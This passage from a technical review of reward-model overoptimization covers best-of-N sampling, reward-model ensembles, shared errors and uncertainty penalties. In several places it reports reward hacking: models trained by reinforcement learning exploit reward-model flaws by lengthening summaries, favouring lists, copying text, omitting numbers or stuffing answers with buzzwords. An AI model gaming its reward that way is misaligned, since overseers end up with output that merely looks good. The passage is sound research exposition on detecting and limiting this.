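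The case for pessimism is strongest when a developer doesn't know how many responses it is safe to sample and has reason to distrust the reward model. With the OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-8,192 sampling made Mistral 7B less accurate than a single random response on all three tasks, and pessimism improved accuracy on all three. Avoiding a large loss on some prompts may be worth accepting a smaller gain on others, depending on how much harm a bad response would do.

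The disagreement is largely about whether real reward models make the kind of errors that the worst case requires. The proof that no method can do better assumes that the method is given the size of the average error but no information about which rare responses the reward model scored wrongly. If a reward model's mistakes follow a recognisable pattern, a sampler could use that pattern to return more of the good rare responses at the same risk. Yu and colleagues attempt this by lowering the scores of responses that look unlike the reward model's training data, and Hsu and colleagues by changing the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt.

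## Do ensembles of reward models help?

A sampler could relax its limits on unusual responses if it could detect which high scores were mistakes. A high score may be a mistake if other reward models trained on the same comparisons score the response much lower. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one. It helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes, because a quirk that only one member overrates has less effect on the combined score.

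### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the members' scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the minimum, and the third subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the result.

Suppose five reward models all give a familiar response 1.5, and give an unusual response 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5.

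| Rule | Familiar response | Unusual response | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | 1.70 | Unusual |
| Minimum | 1.50 | 0.50 | Familiar |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.50 | 1.47 | Familiar |

The last result is close. The squared differences from the mean add up to 1.82, and the variance here is that sum divided by four, the usual estimate from five values. Coste and colleagues divide by five, which would raise the unusual response's score to 1.52 and reverse the choice.

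If the dissenting model is right, the unusual response has a true quality of 0.5, and the two cautious rules avoid a loss of 1.0 by rejecting it. If the other four are right, its true quality is about 2.0, and rejecting it loses 0.5. Rejecting the response is therefore better on average only if the dissenting model has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. That chance can't be determined from the scores. If each of the five models were equally likely to be right, it would be one in five, and choosing by the mean score would be better.

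Using the minimum score also penalizes unusual responses more as the ensemble grows. Suppose the members' scores are normally distributed around true quality, with a standard deviation of 1 for unusual responses and 0.2 for familiar ones. With five members, the lowest score is on average 1.16 below true quality for an unusual response and 0.23 below for a familiar one. An unusual response therefore has to be about 0.9 points better than a familiar one to match its minimum score on average, or about 1.2 points better with ten members.

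*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out another problem with the minimum, which is that it depends on the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores for a prompt. If that constant raised both of the dissenter's scores in the example by two points, the lowest scores would be 1.9 for the unusual response and 1.5 for the familiar one, so the minimum would select the unusual response, and the variance rule would too. The mean would still select the same response as before, because the constant raises both averages equally. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

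### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules follow from one cautious calculation. Imagine an adversary who starts with equal weights on the ensemble's members and may change them to make a response's weighted average score as low as possible. Changing the weights has a cost, so the adversary minimises

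weighted average score + β × KL divergence from equal weights

This is the penalised objective from reinforcement learning with the sign of the score reversed, and its solution has the same form:

new weight = equal weight × exp(−score / β) / Z

Here Z is the plain average of exp(−score / β) over the members. The logarithm of (new weight / equal weight) is therefore −score / β − log Z. Averaging this with the new weights gives the KL divergence, and multiplying by β gives minus the weighted average score, minus β log Z. The weighted average score cancels out of the objective, which leaves

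cautious score = −β × log(average of exp(−score / β))

For the unusual response in the example, the formula gives these results.

| β | Adversary's weight on the dissenter | Cautious score | Mean − variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.66 | −0.58 |

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights is too large for the adversary to move them much, and the cautious score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, so the cautious score approaches the minimum. Between these limits, the formula expands into a series that begins with mean − variance/(2β). If the scores follow a normal distribution, all later terms are zero, so the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) is exact.

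For other distributions the variance rule is an approximation, and it fails when β is small. At β = 0.1 it gives −0.58, which is below the lowest of the five scores and so can't be a weighted average of them. A variance estimated from five members also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the later terms are even harder to estimate. They suggest setting λ from the β of the KL penalty, though they note that the two values of β serve different purposes and need not be equal.

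They also derive an optimistic version, β × log(average of exp(score / β)). It comes from averaging, over the ensemble's members, the factor by which the KL-regularised target multiplies a response's probability. At β = 1 it gives the unusual response 1.83, which is above the mean, so disagreement between members raises a response's score. The choice between the two versions depends on whether a developer worries more about being misled by a high score or about missing a good response.

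### A first test with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues tested the rules using Gao and colleagues' method. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. In some tests they reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the order of that data and in the random starting values of the layer that produces the score.

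With 44-million-parameter members and best-of-N up to N = 12,500, the ensembles' final true quality was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. These percentages are only rough because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The shape of the curves is more informative, since quality never declined as N increased under the minimum or the variance rule, but did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy.

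In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which lowered final quality considerably. In this experiment, the ensemble therefore let the language model move much further from the reference model before quality suffered.

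Training on the mean score also pushed the language model towards responses that the ensemble's members scored differently. With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores rose about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

This test was favourable to ensembles, because randomly reversing labels does not consistently favour any kind of response. By contrast, human annotators who tend to prefer long answers would teach that preference to every member of the ensemble.

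### Members that differ from pretraining onward

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human comparisons and also varied how much the ensemble members differed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), each with a different random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A fine-tuning ensemble contains five reward models built on the same pretrained model, while a pretraining ensemble contains five built on different pretrained models.

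The 25 models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on the responses that best-of-N selected. With 64 samples, the selected summary's average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88 when scored by the model that selected it. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other models that shared its pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. Two models chose the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared pretraining and in 26% if they did not. A workshop paper on the same research, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023), describes best-of-N as promoting the outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

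The next table shows how often responses selected by the 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the reference model's ordinary output, according to a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward models and rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
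| Pretraining ensemble, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and the plain mean was the best way to combine scores. On dialogue, a fine-tuning ensemble with the mean did better than a pretraining ensemble with any other rule. The cautious rules were slightly ahead only in a few cases, such as summaries with the smallest reward models. Because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was judging, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on them. With PaLM 2 as the judge, both kinds of ensemble still beat a single model, and pretraining ensembles were still better for summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds on dialogue.

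Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further and showed the limits of ensembles. With the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the judge's average score for summaries was −1.78 with a single model, −1.31 with a fine-tuning ensemble and −0.82 with a pretraining ensemble. A penalty ten times as strong brought all three to about −0.4, so limiting how far the model moved helped more here than using an ensemble. With the largest reward models and the weakest penalty, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so both kinds of ensemble clearly helped, and by about the same amount.

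Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the outputs and found faults that every member of a pretraining ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the dialogue responses in the training data were lists, compared with about half of the outputs after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, an easy way to avoid errors. Ensembles helped little there.

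Their explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. All five members can therefore give an unusual response a high score without good reason. Most later work on ensembles builds on these two studies, either to explain the remaining errors or to reduce the computation ensembles require.

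### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much error survives averaging. Suppose an ensemble has J members, each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by J²:

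variance of average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/J. With correlated errors, the ensemble does only as well as a smaller number of independent models:

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

Five models with an error correlation of 0.6 have an effective size of 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. The effective size stays below 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, however many models a developer adds.

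The next table extends the earlier best-of-100 example, in which quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Scores used to choose among 100 responses | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.77 |
| Five models, error correlation 0.6 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited models, error correlation 0.6 | 1.98 |
| Five models, independent errors | 2.29 |
| A perfect judge | 2.51 |

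Correlation removes about two thirds of the benefit that five independent models would bring.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the KL-regularised target. When the target uses the mean score of J reward models, its true quality approaches a limit as J grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. If the errors of separately trained reward models average zero on every response, the limit is the quality that a perfect reward model would give. If training pushes all the models towards the same mistake, the limit is the quality that results from optimising that mistake. The theorem doesn't show how many models are enough, because its bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2 × highest score / β) / β. For scores up to 1 and β = 0.1, that is nearly 5 billion.

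Disagreement between ensemble members does not measure the error they share. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the average error has a variance of 0.68, of which 0.60 comes from error common to all five models. The expected variance of the five scores around their own mean is 0.32, and it comes entirely from individual errors, most of which averaging removes. The models can therefore agree perfectly on a score that is far wrong, or disagree widely when their average is fairly reliable.

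Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate a response's quality from an error that every model shares. Each score is the response's true quality plus the model's error. If we add any pattern of changes that averages zero across the possible responses to their true quality, and subtract it from every model's error, the scores stay the same, and so does anything calculated from them. If all five models give a response 2.0, its quality may be 2.0 and they all judged it correctly, or its quality may be 0 and they all overrated it by two points. The same reasoning applies to a good response in a rare style that every model underrates.

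Detecting shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers, or a justified assumption about how the errors arise. A stronger reward model is an imperfect substitute. If its errors are independent of the ensemble's, they look exactly like an error that all the members share, because subtracting its noisy estimate of quality from each member's score adds the same noise to every estimated error. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this, but such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as outside measures, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

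### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first tested groups of up to four reward models, measuring their errors against a separate reward model from the Llama family. The group of four had one model built on Gemma, one built on Mistral and two from the DeBERTa family. Its effective size was about 1.5, whichever of two small language models wrote the responses. With N = 32, going from one reward model to four cut the winner's overstated quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The winner's shortfall from the best available response shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The test compared particular groups, so some of the difference may come from which models were in them rather than how many. Noise in the Llama-based measure may also make the effective size look smaller than it is.

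The second audit tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K problems, where checking the final answer gives a solution's true quality. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem. On the 120 test problems, the best single reward model picked a correct solution 7.5% of the time, the mean of all five 10.0%, and the minimum and the variance rule each 10.8%. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean, including one that weighted the reward models according to how their errors varied together.

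Using all five models together beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also made the winning scores less inflated. The language model solved only about 3% of its attempts, so this is a narrow test, and stronger models could behave differently. But stronger judges may not be more independent. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which a panel of nine frontier language models from seven families was worth only about two independent votes when used as judges.

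### How well does disagreement predict error?

Even if disagreement between reward models cannot reveal the errors they share, it could still show where individual models are likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, before the studies of overoptimization began. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. They measured how much the ensemble members disagreed on each comparison and how far the ensemble's prediction was from the correct probability.

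The rank correlation between ensemble members' disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's predictions were still well calibrated overall, which shows that a reward model can be calibrated on average without reliably indicating which of its predictions are wrong. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

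Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Later results from pretraining ensembles support this, though those experiments measured the quality of the selected responses, not how well disagreement predicted error. Gleave and Irving studied only summaries and models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters. They also speculated that ensembles with thousands of members might give adequate estimates, since the correlation was still rising with ensemble size.

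With a correlation this weak, a penalty for disagreement lowers the scores of many unusual responses that the ensemble judges correctly and leaves the scores of many overrated ones unchanged.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models with 7 billion parameters each take five times the memory of one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to reduce this memory use. In a linear-layer ensemble, all members share one language model and differ only in the final scoring layer. In a LoRA ensemble, each member also has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model while the original weights stay fixed.

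An ensemble takes the least computation when its members share everything except the final layer, because the language model then processes each response only once. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three final layers on a shared model with 1.3 billion parameters gave about the same true quality in reinforcement learning as three separate models. Training also took one pass over the data instead of three. But the members share the same internal representation of each response, so none of them can use a feature that the representation lacks.

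Adapters allow somewhat more variety. They save memory and training compute, though each member still has to process the response separately. Using GPT-4 as the judge, Zhang and colleagues found that a LoRA ensemble of three did about as well as an ensemble of three full models in best-of-N, with N up to 200. Both did better than a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the LoRA ensemble did better than the linear-layer one, while the full ensemble needed too much memory to run. Taking the mean of the members' scores gave similar results to a more cautious rule, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The adapters worked well only after Zhang and colleagues first trained the entire shared model on comparisons, so the members also shared that part of their reward training.

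In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar. Disagreement between members rose quickly early in reinforcement learning, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from the overoptimized ones that came later. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters' weights in different directions, and disagreement then rose more gradually. Training their five-member ensemble updated weights equal to 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The ensemble's accuracy on dialogue comparisons was 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for one fully trained reward model.

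Zhai and colleagues eliminated overoptimization in a test on summaries by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation among the ensemble members' scores from the reward. They warn, however, that this penalty may keep the language model away from unfamiliar outputs "whether these outputs are high-quality or low-quality". They list excessive caution about good responses that are only slightly unfamiliar as one of the method's limitations.

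In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues proposed merging the members into one reward model by averaging their weights. Each weight in the merged model is the average of the corresponding weights in several separately trained ones, so it takes no more memory or compute to run than a single model. Hahami and colleagues note that merging loses the information about how the members' scores differ. For the unusual response in the first example, a merged model would return one number, with no sign that one of the five models had scored the response far lower, so a sampler could not use the minimum or the variance rule.

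Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the work on adapters and weight averaging studied only reward models that share their pretraining. These methods avoid pretraining several language models, but they therefore lack the differences between members that helped most in the Google experiments.

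## Can one reward model recognise what it does not know?

An ensemble needs several reward models, and it cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Several research groups have instead tried to measure uncertainty with a single reward model. How a sampler should use that measure depends on the source of the uncertainty. A reward model's score for a response may be uncertain because the training data contained too few relevant comparisons, or because it contained plenty but people disagreed about them.

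### Too little data or too many opinions

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from too little relevant data, and aleatoric if it would remain however much data one collected. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives a standard formula that separates them. It considers all the models that fit the training data about equally well, and adds two parts:

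total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average variance that each model predicts

If a model gives response A a probability p of winning a comparison, it predicts a variance of p × (1 − p). Two invented cases show the difference.

| Comparison | Chance that A wins, according to the models | Total variance | From too little data | From disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two comic poems | All say 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
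| Two proofs in rare notation | Half say 95%, half say 5% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The average prediction is 50% in both cases. More comparisons of proofs in this notation would show which half of the models is right, whereas more comparisons of the poems would only confirm that readers' tastes differ.

Annotators often disagree, mostly for reasons other than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted small samples of the disputed pairs by cause, and a pair could have more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift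 necklace, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. Ambiguous requests played a part in 20% and 22% of the samples, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%.

The scores from ordinary reward models don't reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps on disputed pairs were similar to those on pairs where annotators agreed. Even when most annotators called a pair a tie, a Skywork reward model gave the higher-scoring response an average 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% when annotators agreed on a winner.

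If a reward model did predict the spread of opinion, a developer could penalise that spread, but the penalty would fall on responses that many people want. One of the disputed prompts asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. If everyone rated a plain explanation 3 out of 5, while 60% of people gave a technical one 5 and the rest gave it 1, the technical explanation would have the higher average, 3.4, but a variance of 3.84. Subtracting half the variance would lower its score to 1.48, well below the plain explanation's 3. More data would not reduce the penalty. With 10,000 ratings, we would know the technical explanation's average to within about 0.02, but the penalty would still be 1.92.

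Training on comparisons can neglect a minority's needs even without a penalty for disagreement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, is very valuable to a few users and a slight nuisance to the rest. If it is worth 10 points to 20% of users and −1 point to the rest, its average value is 1.2 points. But 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores the answer that includes it about 1.4 points lower. A penalty for disagreement would lower that score further.

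### Predicting the range of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. The simplest kind predicts a mean and a variance, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A beats B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. They state that the variance is not meant to capture uncertainty from limited data, and that the spread can remain even with infinite data.

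The size of this variance is partly arbitrary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. This matters for a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, because the means scale with that number while the variances scale with its square.

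| Scale | A: mean and standard deviation | B: mean and standard deviation | Chance that A wins | A: mean − 0.5 × variance | B: mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 0.5 | 70% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Ten times larger | 20 and 10 | 14 and 5 | 70% | −30 | 1.5 |

The two scales fit any set of comparisons equally well, but the rule selects A on one and B on the other. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues fix the scale itself with two extra labels per response, which record whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and a high one. If a response exceeds a low standard of 0 with probability 84% and a high standard of 1 with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

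A mean and a variance still describe a single cluster of opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings of the same item often fall into separate clusters or opposite camps. A quantile reward model can represent these groupings. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained one to predict evenly spaced percentiles of the ratings that a response would get. For the 90th percentile, the training loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below.

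Dorka says this model captures aleatoric uncertainty, and proposes using it to "penalize responses with significant disagreement". The penalty scores each response by the average of −exp(−λ × rating) over the predicted distribution, which gives low ratings extra weight. With λ = 1/β, this ranks responses exactly as the cautious score for ensembles does. Hahami and colleagues, who derived that score, argue that reward models should predict distributions in general. The formula treats spread from missing data and spread from differences in taste the same way, so a developer who uses it has to know which kind the model has learned to predict.

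Developers sometimes want to penalise disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others reward avoiding harm. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. One of the models, the categorical model, predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores. The cautious versions of the models score a response by the value that only 1% of its predicted distribution falls below.

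| Reward model | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak scores well on helpfulness and badly on harm, so its predicted distribution is wide, and the cautious rule rejects it. This is reasonable when one side of a disagreement concerns harm, but the same rule also rejects the technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat, where the disagreement is only about taste.

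None of these models is built to recognise unfamiliar text. The network predicts the variance as well as the score, and training corrects both only on responses like those in the data, so an unfamiliar response could get a wrong score and a small variance. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a model that predicts a distribution to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble of such models to measure epistemic uncertainty by how much its members differ.

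### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head estimates epistemic uncertainty with a single network. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, z, called an embedding, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Ordinary training finds one set of weights. The Bayesian version keeps a normal distribution over weights, centred on the best set and wider in directions that the data say little about. The uncertainty of a score is then

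uncertainty = √(z′ H⁻¹ z)

The matrix H measures how much information the training data contain about each direction. It starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. Each comparison then adds dd′, where d is z of the preferred response minus z of the rejected response, so H grows in the directions in which the compared responses differed.

Suppose the embedding has only two features, the amount of detail in a response and whether it is in verse. The starting matrix has 1 in both diagonal entries. The data contain 99 comparisons in which one response has one unit more detail than the other, and none in which only one response is in verse. H is then diagonal, with entries 100 and 1, and the formula becomes

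uncertainty = √(detail² / 100 + verse² / 1)

A response with one unit of detail and no verse has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a response in verse with no extra detail has an uncertainty of 1. If their scores are 1 and 2, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.9 and 1.0, so the verse response still ranks higher. Subtracting twice the uncertainty leaves 0.8 and 0, so the detailed response ranks higher.

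This penalty shrinks as data accumulate. Another 99 comparisons between verse and prose would reduce the uncertainty about verse to 0.1, regardless of which responses the annotators preferred or how much they disagreed. The full formula also weights each comparison by p × (1 − p), which is largest when the model predicts an even split, so those comparisons reduce the uncertainty most. *RewardUQ* omits this weight to save computation.

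A sampler that chooses between two responses needs the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty of either score. If someone asks for a poem, every candidate is in verse, and the embeddings of two candidates might differ only by one unit of detail. Each score might have an uncertainty of about 1, while the uncertainty of the gap between them is only 0.1. If the scores are 3 and 2, their ranges are 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, which overlap even though the gap of 1 is well established. A rule that accepts a choice only when the ranges don't overlap would needlessly reject this one.

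The method can't use a distinction that the embedding lacks, so it may assign equal uncertainty to a correct proof and to nonsense written in the same rare notation. Ensembles whose members share one embedding have this limitation too.

### What happened when researchers compared the methods

*RewardUQ* compared the Bayesian head with three ensemble-like alternatives. The first has several small scoring networks on a shared language model, and the second has several LoRA adapters. The third uses a model trained by DPO and switches off random parts of its internal state each time it scores a response, so that repeated scores differ. The training data were three public sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The researchers started from either general Qwen3 language models or Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. They tested everything on RewardBench,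 a standard set of fixed comparisons.

The Bayesian head performed best in most settings, but worse than the small scoring networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model's weights fixed performed much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, whose embeddings already suited the task. When they started from a general model, they performed worse than the two methods that also retrain the language model.

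The ranking measure may explain part of this result. It calls a choice confident if the two responses' ranges don't overlap, then rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident wrong ones:

ranking score = confident and correct / (correct + 0.2 × wrong) − confident and wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × correct)

Suppose a reward model is right in 80 of 100 comparisons, and is confident in 40 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. It scores 0.42. A second model that is also right in 80 but reports no uncertainty, and so counts as confident every time, scores 0.40. Raising the second model's accuracy to 90% would raise its score to 0.62. The score therefore depends heavily on ordinary accuracy, and a more accurate starting model could rank higher without being any better at recognising its own mistakes.

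The four methods were about equally well calibrated. But the test of their ranges only penalises ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place, so very wide ranges pass. *RewardUQ* also did not use any of the methods to train a language model or choose among samples, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. RewardBench contains few responses that were selected because a reward model overrated them, and those are the most important ones to recognise during sampling.

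### Calibrated ranges for reinforcement learning

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a method for use during training. It combines a quantile reward model with a calibration step:

1. The reward model predicts evenly spaced percentiles of the rating that a response would get, which divide the scale into bands. The median serves as the score.
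2. On held-out data, the method counts how many neighbouring bands it needs to include the true rating of each response.
3. It finds the number of bands that is enough for 90% of the held-out responses.
4. For a new response, it takes the narrowest block with that many bands, and uses the block's width as the uncertainty.

The method then adjusts GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response. Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8.0, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20.0. The average of the four responses is 9.0, so the long answer has an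 advantage of +1.66 and the concise one has an advantage of −0.15. Training would push the language model towards the long answer and slightly away from the concise one, even though the concise one is good.

Their remedy multiplies each advantage by a weight that is close to 1 when the range is narrow and close to 0 when it is wide. This is gentler than a penalty because it reduces a disputed response's influence, whether its advantage is positive or negative, instead of lowering its score. But it solves only half of the problem in their example, because the formula still uses the plain average of the group. The long answer has raised that average to 9.0, so the concise answer remains below average and training still discourages it.

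The tests covered predictions on fixed data. On the half of the responses it was most confident about, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on a safety dataset. The best competing methods reached 53%, 77% and 95.5% on the halves they were most confident about. According to the abstract, the method also reduces reward hacking (high scores from exploiting a reward model's flaws), but the experiments section includes no reinforcement learning, and the paper lists broader tests of this kind as future work.

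The calibration holds for new responses that resemble the held-out ones, but Pan and colleagues warn that it could fail under a severe shift. It can also fail without a shift because of the winner's curse. A range that misses the true rating for 10% of responses overall is likely to miss it more often for the highest-scoring response out of 100.

### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar internal features

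Yu and colleagues measured unfamiliarity more directly and tested their method on best-of-N. Their idea reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an AI agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly, so that it explores. Their method, called caution, penalises responses that a small network predicts badly. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect the language model's own responses to a set of ordinary prompts. These need no labels.
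2. They run each response through the reward model and record its internal state after the tenth layer.
3. They train a separate, simpler network, the predictor, to produce the same internal state from the same text.
4. For each new candidate, they measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the reward model's actual internal state.
5. They subtract a multiple of this prediction error from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

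The predictor should do well on text like its training data and badly on anything else. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response again.

The language model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the main reward model was a small one from OpenAssistant. The predictor learned only from responses to GSM8K training problems. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

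| Prompts | Score alone | Score and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline from oversampling and raised the peak by about three points. Caution therefore beat best-of-N even when N was well chosen, which the chi-squared method seldom did.

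The last column shows results for the penalty alone, where the sampler ignores the reward model's score and returns the response whose internal features were easiest to predict, roughly the most typical one. On GSM8K this did almost as well as combining the penalty with the score. On BigBench-Hard it did twice as well, so the score was doing harm even after the correction. All three methods return a random response when N is 1, so the peaks in the table imply that a random response was right at most about 17% of the time. Choosing the most typical response therefore beat a random choice by about five points, without any judgment of quality. Yu and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that the penalty favours familiar patterns when the score is unreliable. They don't compare the penalty with a majority vote among the answers, which is a simpler way to favour what the language model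 usually produces.

They also varied the penalty's weight on GSM8K from 0 (score alone) to 1 (penalty alone), and tried a version in which the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model.

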